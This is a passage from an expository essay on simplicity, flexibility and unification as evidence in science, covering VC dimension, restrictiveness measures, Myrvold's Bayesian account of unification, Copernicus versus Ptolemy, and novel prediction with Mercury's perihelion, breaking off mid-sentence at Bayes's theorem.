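A puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the 1950s challenges this answer. An object is "grue" if it is green until the end of the 21st century and blue afterwards. Someone who grew up with this word could insist that an object that stays grue has not changed, and someone who grew up with the odd notation for distance could likewise insist that Newton's law is the one that changes. Maxwell replies that this is not what people ordinarily mean by "remains the same". He adds that a person convinced that grass is grue could tell whether the century had ended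 by looking at the grass, while a person convinced that it is green could not. Similarly, a user of the odd notation needs a calendar to convert a measured distance into "*d*²".

This reply is good enough for scientists who already agree on what it means to measure the same quantity on two days, but it doesn't prove that they have agreed on the right thing. Maxwell's criterion requires a vocabulary its users already accept, just as comparing program lengths requires a programming language.

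Unity is also different from empirical content. Once the date is stated, the patchwork theory forbids as much as Newton's, since at any moment it allows only one force between two given bodies. But a policy of adding exceptions as needed rules out almost nothing. Maxwell describes such a policy, in which one keeps an accepted theory and adds a separate law to match the observations wherever the theory fails or makes no prediction. Each resulting theory is definite and fits more of the data than the original did, but its author could have matched any other observations equally well. The fit is therefore worth little, which one can see only by considering every theory the author might have produced.

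### Flexibility and the VC dimension

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to measure the flexibility of a whole family of rules. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, introduces it with the example of a camera that photographs passing fish. Each image is a point on a plane, with size on one axis and brightness on the other, and each rule divides the plane into "seabass" and "not seabass".

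A family of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the family gives those labels. The VC dimension of the family is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules that divide the plane with a straight line shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line can separate one diagonally opposite pair from the other. This family therefore has a VC dimension of three.

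A family of rules has infinite VC dimension if it shatters sets of every size, and a family with one adjustable number can do this. One example is the family that labels a number *x* positive when sin(*ax*) is greater than zero. Setting *a* = π labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all positive. Adding 10π to *a* makes the first point negative, adding 100π makes the second negative, and adding 1,000π makes the third negative. With *a* = 101π, for example, the three values are sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive. Combining these additions produces all eight patterns, and the method works for any number of points chosen in this way. The digits of the parameter encode the labels, as in Boué's formula.

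Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved what this measure has to do with prediction. Suppose someone draws *m* labelled examples at random, and new cases will come from the same source. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of mistakes on the examples then differs from the expected share on new cases by no more than

*c* √((VC dimension − log *δ*) / *m*),

where *c* is a constant. This holds for every rule in the family at once, including whichever one the analyst picks after seeing the examples. Four times as many examples halve the bound. At 95% confidence, raising the VC dimension from 3 to 100 makes it about four times as wide. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee that holds whatever the source. The sine family illustrates why: for a set it shatters, two values of *a* can agree on every example seen so far and disagree on the next case.

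Sterkenburg argues that the VC dimension is a better measure of simplicity than the number of parameters because it does not depend on how the theory is worded. Rewriting a formula can change its number of parameters but not which labellings the family can produce. The VC dimension also describes the family as a whole rather than its individual members. A family of a few very complicated curves has a small VC dimension, so a theory that takes pages to state may still rule out almost everything.

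A low VC dimension guarantees only that a rule's poor performance will show up in the data. In the extreme case, a family with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, and that rule may be wrong about every fish. Choosing a family that contains a good rule requires knowledge of the subject, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Models from a family with a high VC dimension can still predict well. Large neural networks belong to families so flexible that the VC bound is useless, and they can fit their training data perfectly, yet they often do well on new data. Researchers commonly explain this by proposing that training favours simple networks among all those that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that these explanations rely on properties of individual networks, such as small connection weights, and that no theorem links those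 properties to success on new cases. Because a perfect fit is still poor evidence that such a network has found a regularity, the evidence has to come from its performance on data it had no opportunity to fit.

### What a good fit leaves out

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler made a similar complaint about psychology in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000). Psychologists often supported a theory by adjusting its parameters and showing that the resulting curve fit the data closely. Roberts and Pashler argue that a reader can't tell how strongly such a fit supports the theory without knowing which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether anyone had reason to expect them.

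Suppose a theory of memory fits data in which people recall fewer words as time passes. If its parameters could also be set to make recall improve over time, the fit is no evidence that forgetting works as the theory describes. Even if the theory rules out improvement, the measurements may be so variable that a rising curve would fit them too. And if the data are precise but the theory rules out only improvement, it passes a test that every other theory of forgetting would also have passed. Roberts and Pashler looked for theories in psychology that were supported mainly by good fits and later led to clear progress, and they found none.

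In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a score that penalises theories for flexibility. The score is a theory's hit rate, the share of observations it gets right, minus its area, the share of all possible outcomes it allows. A theory that allows half of all outcomes and gets 90% of observations right scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. One that allows 5% of outcomes and gets 60% right scores higher, at 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, despite more misses. A theory that people maximise some utility function, with no limits on the function, allows any behaviour and scores 1 − 1 = 0.

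Selten's score works for theories that divide outcomes into allowed and forbidden ones, but Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that it breaks down for formulas with adjustable numbers. Suppose there are two outcomes to predict, each between 0 and 1, so that every possible pair is a point in a square. A theory that the two outcomes are always equal allows only the points on a diagonal. Boué's encoding, with 8 bits for each outcome, allows only the points on 256 steep line segments, but every point in the square is within 1/256 of one of them. Lines have no area, so by Selten's score both theories rule out almost everything.

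Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, avoid this problem by asking how closely a theory can approximate data that nobody observed. The analyst generates many hypothetical data sets at random, fits the theory to each, and compares its error with that of a naive prediction that has no adjustable numbers. The theory's restrictiveness is the average ratio:

*r* = average of (error of the best-fitting version of the theory) / (error of the naive prediction).

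A restrictiveness near 0 means that the theory could have fitted almost anything, and one near 1 means that it does little better than the naive prediction on most conceivable data. In the square, suppose that the naive prediction is ½ for both outcomes, the error is the squared distance, and the hypothetical data are spread evenly. The theory that the outcomes are equal then has a restrictiveness of exactly ½, because a point's squared distances from the two diagonals add up to its squared distance from the centre, by Pythagoras, and each diagonal accounts for half of that on average, by symmetry. Boué's encoding has a restrictiveness close to 0.

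Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value gambles. In this theory, people judge gains and losses from a starting point and give distorted weights to probabilities. In the data, people valued 50 gambles, each with two possible prizes. A version of the theory with three parameters predicted these valuations almost as well as any method could. But it also fitted random valuations that never ranked a worse gamble above a better one quite well, so its success with real people is weaker evidence than it looks. A version with only the two probability-weighting parameters did about as well on the real data and was substantially more restrictive.

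They found the opposite for a model of how people play unfamiliar games, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. They tested it on 466 games with three options for each player. The model fitted most hypothetical patterns of play badly whatever its parameters, but it fitted real play much better. A rival model with the same number of parameters was even more restrictive and fitted the real data better, so a more restrictive model does not have to fit real data worse.

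A theory's restrictiveness depends on which hypothetical data the analyst regards as conceivable. In the square, an analyst who was sure in advance that the two outcomes would be nearly equal would generate only points near the diagonal, so the theory that they are equal would have a restrictiveness close to 0. Fudenberg and colleagues consider this choice a matter of judgement and recommend trying several alternatives.

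Einsiedler adds that economists rarely treat a theory as just a formula. Anyone who knows the literature on prospect theory has a good idea of its usual parameter values and would use them to predict a new experiment. Einsiedler therefore draws parameter values at random from the range that earlier studies support and makes predictions without any fitting. On gambles over gains from the same experiment, these predictions achieved 66% of the predictive success that prospect theory has when fitted to the data. The formula alone excludes little conceivable behaviour, but fixing the usual parameter values in advance excludes most of what the formula allows.

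Expected utility theory, the older view that people weight the value of each prize by its actual probability, kept 85% of its fitted success. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what a gamble seemed to be worth, kept only 3%. Since Einsiedler averages over the full range of values in the literature, a low figure can mean that earlier studies disagreed or that their values are wrong for these subjects. Either way, nearly all of disappointment aversion's success on this experiment came from choosing its parameters after seeing the results.

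## When is bringing separate facts under one theory evidence for it?

A theorist with enough adjustable parameters can fit one set of facts and then choose new values to fit the next. Newton had less freedom because he used the same laws and the same constant *G* for planets and falling stones. Scientists often treat unification of this kind as a sign that a theory is true. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and about whether unification is what makes a theory explanatory.

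### Counting facts and counting arguments

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, discusses the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can derive from it the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If they could derive nothing else, Friedman argues, they would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also let them derive how fast different gases diffuse (Graham's law) and how much heat is needed to warm them. Physicists then have to accept one unexplained fact instead of three. Friedman holds that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given, however strange the remaining facts are.

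It is hard to say what counts as one fact. Joining the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with the word "and" turns four laws into one sentence, but the unification is spurious because it is only in the wording. We cannot just say that the sentence is "really" four laws, because any law *S* can also be split into two parts, any consequence *P* of *S* and "if *P*, then *S*".

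Friedman answers by asking what grounds people could have for accepting each part. Someone can have good grounds for accepting the Boyle–Charles law without having good grounds for all four laws, so the long sentence counts as four. But the only grounds for accepting "if *P*, then the laws of mechanics hold" may be grounds for accepting the laws of mechanics, so that split doesn't count. Friedman admitted he had little to say about when one claim is acceptable independently of another, although his method of counting depends on it.

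Philip Kitcher proposed counting argument patterns instead, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989). An argument pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling them. One pattern might contain the sentence "organisms with two copies of *A* develop *P*", with the instruction to replace *A* with the name of a gene variant and *P* with the name of a trait. A biologist can use this pattern to derive which people develop sickle-cell anaemia, and can do the same for many other inherited conditions. Kitcher held that the best explanations derive many conclusions from few patterns.

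Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent, meaning that their conditions are hard to satisfy. Without this requirement, the pattern "*X*, therefore *X*" would count as the best unification, since it yields every accepted statement. A pattern that can deliver any conclusion fits whatever is observed, as does the claim that planets move in some curve. Kitcher does not specify how to weigh stringency against the number of patterns and conclusions. Blanco, Ginnobili and Lorenzano (2019), in *The unifying power of scientific theories*, object that the requirement fits badly with the great unifying theories, whose applications differ widely.

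Stringency also fails to rule out arguments that derive facts from themselves. In *Explanation and determination* (2011), which revises a 2007 article, Gijsbers explains that one can replace any good pattern with "*X*, therefore *X*" and the instruction that *X* must be one of the original pattern's conclusions. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, but it explains nothing.

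Kitcher saw this problem in 1981 and added a rule that a unification is spurious if loosening the pattern's filling instructions would let the pattern yield any sentence at all. Gijsbers shows that this rule excludes both too much and too little. It excludes the inference from "*X*" and "if *X*, then *Y*" to "*Y*", although such an inference can explain why a rose is red, as when it is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. It allows "*X* is bigger than the moon, therefore *X* is bigger than the moon", because even with loose instructions this pattern yields only sentences saying that something is bigger than the moon.

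Gijsbers thinks that Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem. In their account, every added hypothesis reduces unification, and only deriving data that previously stood alone increases it. A hypothesis that covers a single datum therefore reduces unification overall, and deriving a fact from itself adds nothing. This resembles the two-part code, which also counts the length of the hypothesis against it.

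### Explanation without unity, and unity without explanation

Even with a satisfactory measure of unification, Gijsbers argues, it would be neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation.

Gijsbers uses a flagpole and its shadow to show that unification isn't sufficient for explanation. We can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains anything. Kitcher replied that scientists already have a pattern that derives the sizes of all objects from how they formed and later changed, and that patterns using shadows are a poor substitute because some objects are transparent or unlit. Gijsbers answers with a reversed pattern, which derives an object's earlier states from its later ones. Because the known fundamental laws work in both directions of time, the reversed pattern yields just as many conclusions and is equally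 unifying, but it explains causes by their effects. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (Barnes, 1992) also concludes that Kitcher's account can't show why only one direction is explanatory.

Gijsbers also gives an example that needs no calculation, in which a town's records show that every member of the Rotary club is bald. If the club is large, this generalisation unifies the records by covering many entries with a single pattern, but belonging to the club isn't what makes a member bald.

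Max Planck's hypothesis that light comes in separate quanta is a counterexample to the claim that an explanation must unify. It explained the spectrum of light from a hot body, but it conflicted with the wave theory, which connected many other facts, so accepting it would have made physics less unified. At first almost everyone, including Planck, was unwilling to accept it as true, but anyone who did would have had a good explanation of the spectrum.

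Gijsbers concludes that people prefer unifying explanations because they find the premises easier to believe. If so, the important issue is whether unity is a good reason to believe those premises.

### Are explanatory virtues signs of truth?

An explanatory virtue is a feature, such as simplicity, unity or scope, that makes people prefer an explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen regards these virtues as pragmatic, meaning that they may be reasons to work with a theory but are not reasons to think it true. In *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, McCain and Poston (2024) recount one of his arguments, which is that explanatory reasoning leads to hypotheses that contain more information, and that adding information to a hypothesis does not confirm it.

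This is partly right. A theory that covers more is less likely to be true before anyone has checked it, as with Popper's claims about orbits, so scope alone never makes a theory probable. But evidence may greatly raise a low initial probability, and a theory competes mainly with rivals that contradict it, not with its own consequences. McCain and Poston point out that if van Fraassen meant only that a bold theory is no more credible than a logically weaker one, the argument does not threaten inference to the best explanation.

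Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, offer a more direct test. Let *O* be the observation that a person got lung cancer after the age of 50, and *H* the hypothesis that the person had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before that age. Health records show what share of such patients had smoked that much, and this share is a good estimate of the probability of *H* given *O*. Now add *E*, the claim that the smoking, if it happened, would explain the cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher denied this, suggesting that a gene causes both the craving for cigarettes and the disease. But the share of heavy smokers among the patients is the same whichever side is right, so

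*P*(*H* | *O* and *E*) = *P*(*H* | *O*).

Roche and Sober's term for this is that *O* "screens off" *E* from *H*. Once we know *O*, learning *E* adds nothing.

*Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge* (2019) extends the argument to unification. A patient has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus would explain both symptoms. So would a combination of flu, which causes the pleuritis, and Bloom's disease, which causes the rash. In the paper's invented figures, lupus affects 0.5% of the population and 9% of people with both symptoms. The figures for the combination of flu and Bloom's disease are the same. Lupus is the more unified explanation, but a doctor who knows these figures should give each explanation a probability of 9%.

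Roche and Sober also narrow the thesis in the 2019 paper, claiming only that screening off occurs in many realistic cases where people have data on frequencies. They regret an earlier phrase that suggested it was universal. The narrower claim is convincing, because a doctor's records already reflect how often a pair of symptoms comes from one disease or two. But a physicist with a new theory of gravitation has no such records, because nobody has a list of true and false theories from which to calculate a rate.

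McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that knowing an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change given new evidence. For example, two people draw balls without replacement from an urn that holds 1,000 balls, each blue or red, and five of the first ten are blue. Both now give a probability of 1/2 to the next ball being blue. One of them began with no idea of the proportions and treated each as equally likely, while the other has learned why the urn must contain equal numbers of each colour. If the next ten balls are all blue, the first person's probability rises to about 73%. The second person's falls to about 49.5%, because more red balls than blue remain.

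Resilience is real and affects what people should believe later. But both people gave the same answer after ten draws, so the example doesn't show that an explanation makes a hypothesis more probable now. Roche and Sober note in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that McCain and Poston accept screening off in cases like the one about smoking.

Marc Lange raises a different objection in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (2023). He argues that Roche and Sober wrongly assume that explanatory considerations must either count as evidence in themselves or get all their force from background beliefs. In 2017, Lange gave the example of Planck's quanta. If the spectrum of a hot body fits the quantum hypothesis because light really is quantised, we should expect other phenomena, such as the ejection of electrons from metals by light, to fit it too. If the fit is a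 coincidence, we have much less reason to expect this. Roche and Sober reply that calling the fit a coincidence doesn't settle any probabilities, because these depend on background assumptions. Both sides could accept that if a hypothesis makes one fact a reason to expect another, the probabilities should reflect this.

### When one fact is informative about another

Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, measures how much a hypothesis unifies two facts by how much the hypothesis makes one fact informative about the other.

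Suppose a teacher sets a true-or-false question to two students. One hypothesis is that both copied their answer from the same source, and the other is that they worked separately. Under either hypothesis, each student has a probability of 1/2 of answering "true". The hypotheses differ only in the probabilities they give to pairs of answers:

| First student, second student | Copied from the same source | Worked separately |
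|---|---|---|
| true, true | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| true, false | 0 | 1/4 |
| false, true | 0 | 1/4 |
| false, false | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both students answer "true". Neither answer alone supports either hypothesis, since each has a probability of 1/2 whether or not they copied. But the pair has a probability of 1/2 if they copied and 1/4 if they didn't, so it doubles the odds of copying. A teacher who considered the hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give copying a probability of 2/3.

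The copying hypothesis gains this advantage by ruling out two of the four possible pairs of answers. If the answers had differed, the teacher would have had to reject it. The support from unification therefore comes from the hypothesis's empirical content.

To measure the effect, Myrvold defines how much information a fact *B* gives about a fact *A* if a hypothesis *h* is true:

*I*(*A*, *B* | *h*) = log₂ [*P*(*A* | *B*, *h*) / *P*(*A* | *h*)].

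The information is zero if *B* makes no difference to *A*. If *B* makes *A* certain, the information is −log₂ *P*(*A* | *h*), the number of bits in the codeword for *A*. Myrvold also requires that independent pieces of information add up and that small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the measure, and proves that no other formula meets all these conditions. The degree to which *h* unifies the two facts is then the information that *B* gives about *A* if *h* is true, minus the information it gives when we do not assume *h*:

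*U*(*A*, *B*; *h*) = *I*(*A*, *B* | *h*) − *I*(*A*, *B*).

The link with evidence takes only a few steps. By the definition of *I*, the probability of the pair under *h* is

*P*(*A* and *B* | *h*) = *P*(*A* | *h*) × *P*(*B* | *h*) × 2^*I*(*A*, *B* | *h*).

Write the same equation for a rival hypothesis *k*, divide the first equation by the second, and take logarithms:

log₂ [*P*(*A* and *B* | *h*) / *P*(*A* and *B* | *k*)] = log₂ [*P*(*A* | *h*) / *P*(*A* | *k*)] + log₂ [*P*(*B* | *h*) / *P*(*B* | *k*)] + *I*(*A*, *B* | *h*) − *I*(*A*, *B* | *k*).

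The left side is the support that the pair gives to *h* over *k*. The first two terms on the right are the support from each fact alone. The last two together measure how much more *h* unifies the facts than *k* does, because *I*(*A*, *B*) cancels when we subtract one value of *U* from the other. For the students, the right side is 0 + 0 + 1 − 0, or one bit. If they gave matching answers to ten unrelated questions of this kind, the total would be ten bits, and the odds of copying would be 1,024 times their starting value.

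A hypothesis that simply asserts both *A* and *B* makes each of them certain. Given that hypothesis, learning one provides no information about the other, so *I*(*A*, *B* | *h*) is zero. If the two facts were independent to begin with, then by this measure their conjunction does not unify them.

Myrvold's account also avoids an objection of van Fraassen's. Van Fraassen argued that people's probabilities become inconsistent if they raise the probability of a hypothesis in light of the evidence and then raise it again because the hypothesis explains well. Myrvold's account requires no second increase, because the ordinary calculation already includes the effect of unification. Myrvold illustrates this with a preacher who urges a careful reasoner to have more confidence in hypotheses that unify, but who means exactly as much confidence as the reasoner would have anyway.

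### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but at intervals it stops, moves backwards, then resumes its course. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy explained this retrograde motion with two circles. Mars travels round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round the Earth on a larger one. Mars appears to go backwards when the epicycle carries it backwards faster than the centre moves forwards. In Nicolaus Copernicus's system, published in 1543, Earth and Mars both travel round the Sun, and Mars appears to go backwards whenever the faster Earth overtakes it.

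Many people have said that Copernicus's system was better than Ptolemy's because it was simpler. The historian Thomas Kuhn objected that each complete system needed more than thirty circles and that neither was more accurate. He concluded that the initial choice between them could only be a matter of taste. Myrvold thinks this conclusion is premature because the two systems differ in how they relate one fact to another.

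Mars takes 1.88 years to travel once round the sky relative to the stars, and it moves backwards every 2.14 years. In Copernicus's system the first number determines the second. Each year the Earth completes one circuit of the Sun and Mars completes 1/1.88 of one, so the Earth overtakes Mars every

1 / (1 − 1/1.88) ≈ 2.14 years.

The same calculation for Jupiter, which takes 11.86 years to orbit the Sun, gives 1.09 years, again as observed. In a basic Ptolemaic system, by contrast, an astronomer can set the speed on the epicycle to any value, so the system could also have fitted Mars moving backwards three times as often.

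Suppose astronomers who know only that Mars sometimes moves backwards consider 100 intervals equally likely. Once they learn the figure of 1.88 years, Copernicus's system allows only one of these intervals, while the basic Ptolemaic system still allows all 100. The correct interval then favours Copernicus by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the other planets add to the total.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Ptolemy because his system included an extra rule. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. With that rule, 1.88 years determines 2.14 years in Ptolemy's system too, so the data support it as strongly as they support Copernicus's. Myrvold replies that the rule was improbable beforehand, since nothing in the basic system gave astronomers a reason to expect it. If the rule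 selects one possibility in 100, the system with the rule starts with a hundredth of the basic system's probability, and the factor of 100 it gains from the data only offsets this. In the two-part code, a follower of Ptolemy needs an extra 6.6 bits either to state the rule or to record the interval.

These facts don't show that the Earth moves. In Tycho Brahe's system, the planets travel round the Sun while the Sun travels round the Earth, so their relative motions are the same as in Copernicus's system. The intervals between retrograde motions therefore support both systems equally. Ptolemy had also argued that a moving Earth would leave the clouds behind. Someone persuaded by this could reasonably have thought Copernicus's system so improbable that even strong evidence from the planets was not enough reason to reject Ptolemy's at once.

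Myrvold's other example is Newton's law of gravitation. Suppose a single force draws all the planets towards the Sun and gives them an acceleration proportional to *r*^*λ*, where *r* is the distance from the Sun. Newton showed that if the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns by *p* degrees in each revolution, then

*λ* = 1 / (*p*/360 + 1)² − 3.

The axes of the planets' orbits hardly turn, so *p* is close to zero and *λ* is close to −2. The same exponent determines how a planet's period depends on its distance *r* from the Sun. The square of the period is proportional to *r*^(1 − *λ*), which for *λ* = −2 is *r*³, as in Kepler's third law. An astronomer can therefore infer from one planet's orbit how the periods of the others depend on their distances. An astronomer who assumed only that the force was some function of distance, with no preference for any function, could not infer this.

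### Does a common origin count for more?

In 2004 Lange objected that Myrvold's measure sometimes awards support too easily, because joining two unrelated theories would also count as evidence under it. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, recounts this objection. Thomas Blanchard developed the point in 2018 with hypotheses in which a correlation holds by chance. Suppose someone proposes that the two students' answers always match, although nothing connects them. This hypothesis gives every pair of answers the same probability as the copying hypothesis, so two matching answers support it just as strongly, by one bit. Most people would consider it a much worse hypothesis than copying.

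The copying hypothesis traces the two answers to a common origin. Michel Janssen argued in 2002 that inferences of this form have often given scientists substantial grounds for trusting a theory. Myrvold responded in 2017 by distinguishing two kinds of unification. In mutual information unification, the hypothesis makes the facts informative about each other. In common origin unification, it gives them a common cause or some other shared explanation. Myrvold holds that only mutual information adds to the support that the facts provide, and accepts that Lange's stapled theories receive some support. Myrvold defends this by arguing, as Jonah Schupbach had, that Lange assumes from the start that unification must explain something to count as evidence.

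Blanchard agrees with Myrvold about what the facts can support, but thinks a hypothesis that gives them a common origin deserves a higher probability before we consider them. This gives the result most people want, but it means the teacher finds copying more likely than a chance match because of that earlier judgement, not because of the two answers.

The teacher could also collect more evidence by having the students sit the next test in separate rooms with no source to copy from. Their answers should match less regularly if the copying hypothesis is true, and as regularly as before if the other hypothesis is true. Roche and Sober make the same point about smoking. If smoking causes lung cancer, cases should fall when people give up cigarettes, but if Fisher's gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, the rate should stay the same. A claim about a common origin usually has testable consequences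 beyond the correlation that suggested it.

### How surprising is it that a unified theory exists?

Castellani and colleagues think Myrvold's account leaves out another kind of evidence. Scientists who look for a single theory of two subjects often have no reason to expect that one exists. If they find one that fits, they have learned that the data allow a unified theory. Whewell had already stressed this kind of surprise when he described how Newton's law accounted for all of Kepler's laws, although nobody had seen any connection between them.

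Let *u* be the probability, before the search, that the true theory is unified. Let *s* be the probability that some unified theory would fit the known data even if the true theory were not unified. Assume also that finding such a theory says no more about the truth than learning that one exists. Then

*P*(the true theory is unified | someone has found a unified theory that fits) = *u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*s*).

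If *s* is 1, the result is just *u*, so the discovery is no evidence. The smaller *s* is, the more the probability rises.

Their clearest example comes from particle physics. The standard model describes the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces using three separate groups of symmetries. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the known particles fit exactly into the patterns of a single larger group, as they should if the three forces are aspects of one. Castellani and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3.2% of the possible lists of particles would have fitted in this way. If a physicist had given the idea of a single group a probability of 3% beforehand, it should then have risen to

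0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.032) ≈ 0.49.

This is the probability that some unified theory of this type is true. Georgi and Glashow's theory, the first one found, gets only part of it, because other large symmetry groups turned out to fit the same particles. The more theories fit the particles, the less reason there is to believe any one of them.

The authors acknowledge that one could describe the evidence in this case without mentioning unification, since a single group restricts which particles can exist. They also point out that their argument doesn't depend on unity, and would work for any feature that the true theory could plausibly have and that theorists could rarely build into a false one. The argument depends on *s*, which measures the flexibility of everyone who might have built a unified theory, much as parametric complexity measures the flexibility of one model. But outside a few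 well-defined cases like this one, *s* is only an informed guess.

Conspiracy theorists also emphasise how many separate events their theories connect, and they too may be surprised at how well everything fits. Castellani and colleagues answer that the tools for building conspiracy theories are so flexible that *s* is close to 1. Conspiracy theorists are surprised because they underestimate how easily someone could have produced a theory like theirs for almost any set of events.

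Serious scholars can make a similar mistake. One account links the spread of the Indo-European languages to the expansion of farming from Anatolia, starting around the sixth millennium BC. Another links it to horse riders from the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. Each account unified the history of the languages with another major change in prehistory, and each won many supporters. They can't both be right about the main cause, so at least one fitted the known facts well enough to persuade experts even though it was false. That was a reason to put *s* fairly high even before the genetic evidence came in. According to Castellani and colleagues, genetic studies of humans and horses have since made both accounts more doubtful and may require a more complex explanation, with no single process behind the spread.

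## Does it matter whether the facts were known first?

The scholars who traced the Indo-European languages to farmers or to horse riders knew most of the facts before they proposed their theories, as does almost anyone who writes a compact account of a field. They accommodate the facts, which means they fit a theory to what is already known rather than predict what isn't. Whewell thought a theory couldn't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts.

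The example of the invented planet partly supports both sides. Suppose the astronomer who fitted an ellipse to three distances finds the fourth in a century-old logbook, and it is 96 million kilometres, as the formula requires. That record supports the ellipse as strongly as a new observation would. The first three distances don't, because the astronomer used them to build the formula and could have fitted an ellipse to many other distances.

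### From unexpected facts to unused ones

Around 1970 Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's philosophy of science, used prediction to judge scientific progress. He described scientists as working in research programmes, where they keep a hard core of principles and adjust other assumptions when observations conflict with their predictions. An adjustment is progress only if it adds excess content, meaning that the new version predicts some novel fact the old one didn't cover. Lakatos also wanted some of these predictions to come true. Worrall notes that Adams and Leverrier's adjustment had excess content, because observers could look for the extra planet they had assumed. A creationist who holds that God drew the fossils into the rocks also removes a conflict with observation, but can't derive anything from this beyond the fossils already found.

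*On Novel Facts* (Carrier, 1988) traces how the definition of a novel fact changed. Lakatos first required that the fact be unknown and that accepted knowledge make it improbable. That definition would have denied Newton any credit for deriving Kepler's laws, so Lakatos also admitted old facts that a programme explains in a new way. Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that almost any new theory describes old facts in new terms, so nearly any old fact would count as novel. He proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that guided the theorist. Worrall turned this into a rule against using a fact twice, first to build a theory and then to support it. Philosophers now call a fact use-novel if the theorist did not use it in building the theory, even if it was already known.

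Zahar's definition makes the strength of the evidence depend on how the theorist arrived at the theory. Alan Musgrave pointed out that if two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the same fact could support it for one and not for the other. Carrier adds that historians often can't tell which route a scientist took. Some think Antoine Lavoisier came to the oxygen theory of combustion by studying the gas that escapes when chemists turn metal oxides back into metal. Others think he wanted to explain why metals gain weight when they form oxides. On Zahar's definition, the gain in weight supports the theory if the first group is right but not if the second is.

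Worrall's later answer was to ask whether a theorist needs the fact to arrive at the theory. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, explain this with the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. An experimenter can shine the light through two narrow slits and calculate the wavelength from the bright bands on a screen:

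wavelength = (distance between slits × distance between bands) / distance to screen.

If two slits are half a millimetre apart and produce bands 1.18 millimetres apart on a screen a metre away, the wave theory gives a wavelength of 0.00059 millimetres. This is no reason to accept the theory, since a different spacing would just have given a different wavelength. But if the experimenter then uses a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, the same wavelength means the first dark band should lie 5.9 millimetres from the centre. If it does, this supports the wave theory, even if someone had measured the band years before.

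The same distinction explains why some claims built from data are nearly certain. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score. The claim about the average is built entirely from the scores, yet nobody would ask for a further test, because nobody doubts that the class has an average.

### Mercury's perihelion

A planet's perihelion is the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. Mercury's perihelion slowly moves round the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. In the middle of the nineteenth century Leverrier found a remainder that Newton's theory did not explain. By 1915 astronomers put it at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5 (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In that year Albert Einstein derived the extra movement from general relativity, his new theory of gravitation:

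movement per orbit, in radians = 6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is Newton's constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* Mercury's average distance from the Sun and *e* a measure of how elongated its orbit is. Scientists had measured all of these without using the remainder. The formula gives 0.104 seconds of arc per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43.

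In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for the unexplained part of the turning of Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. He chose that number to fit Mercury, so Mercury's orbit was no evidence for his law, whereas Einstein had no such number to adjust. Hall's law did have empirical content beyond Mercury's orbit, because it implied that the Moon's orbit should also turn slightly faster, but later work on the Moon's motion ruled this out.

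According to Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style* (2017), nearly all physicists then and now have regarded Mercury's perihelion as the strongest of the three early tests of general relativity. The other two, the bending of starlight by the Sun and the reddening of light by gravity, concerned effects nobody had yet measured.

### Can an old fact raise a probability?

Many philosophers hold the Bayesian view that evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. Einstein's success is awkward for them. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a theory *T* given evidence *E* is

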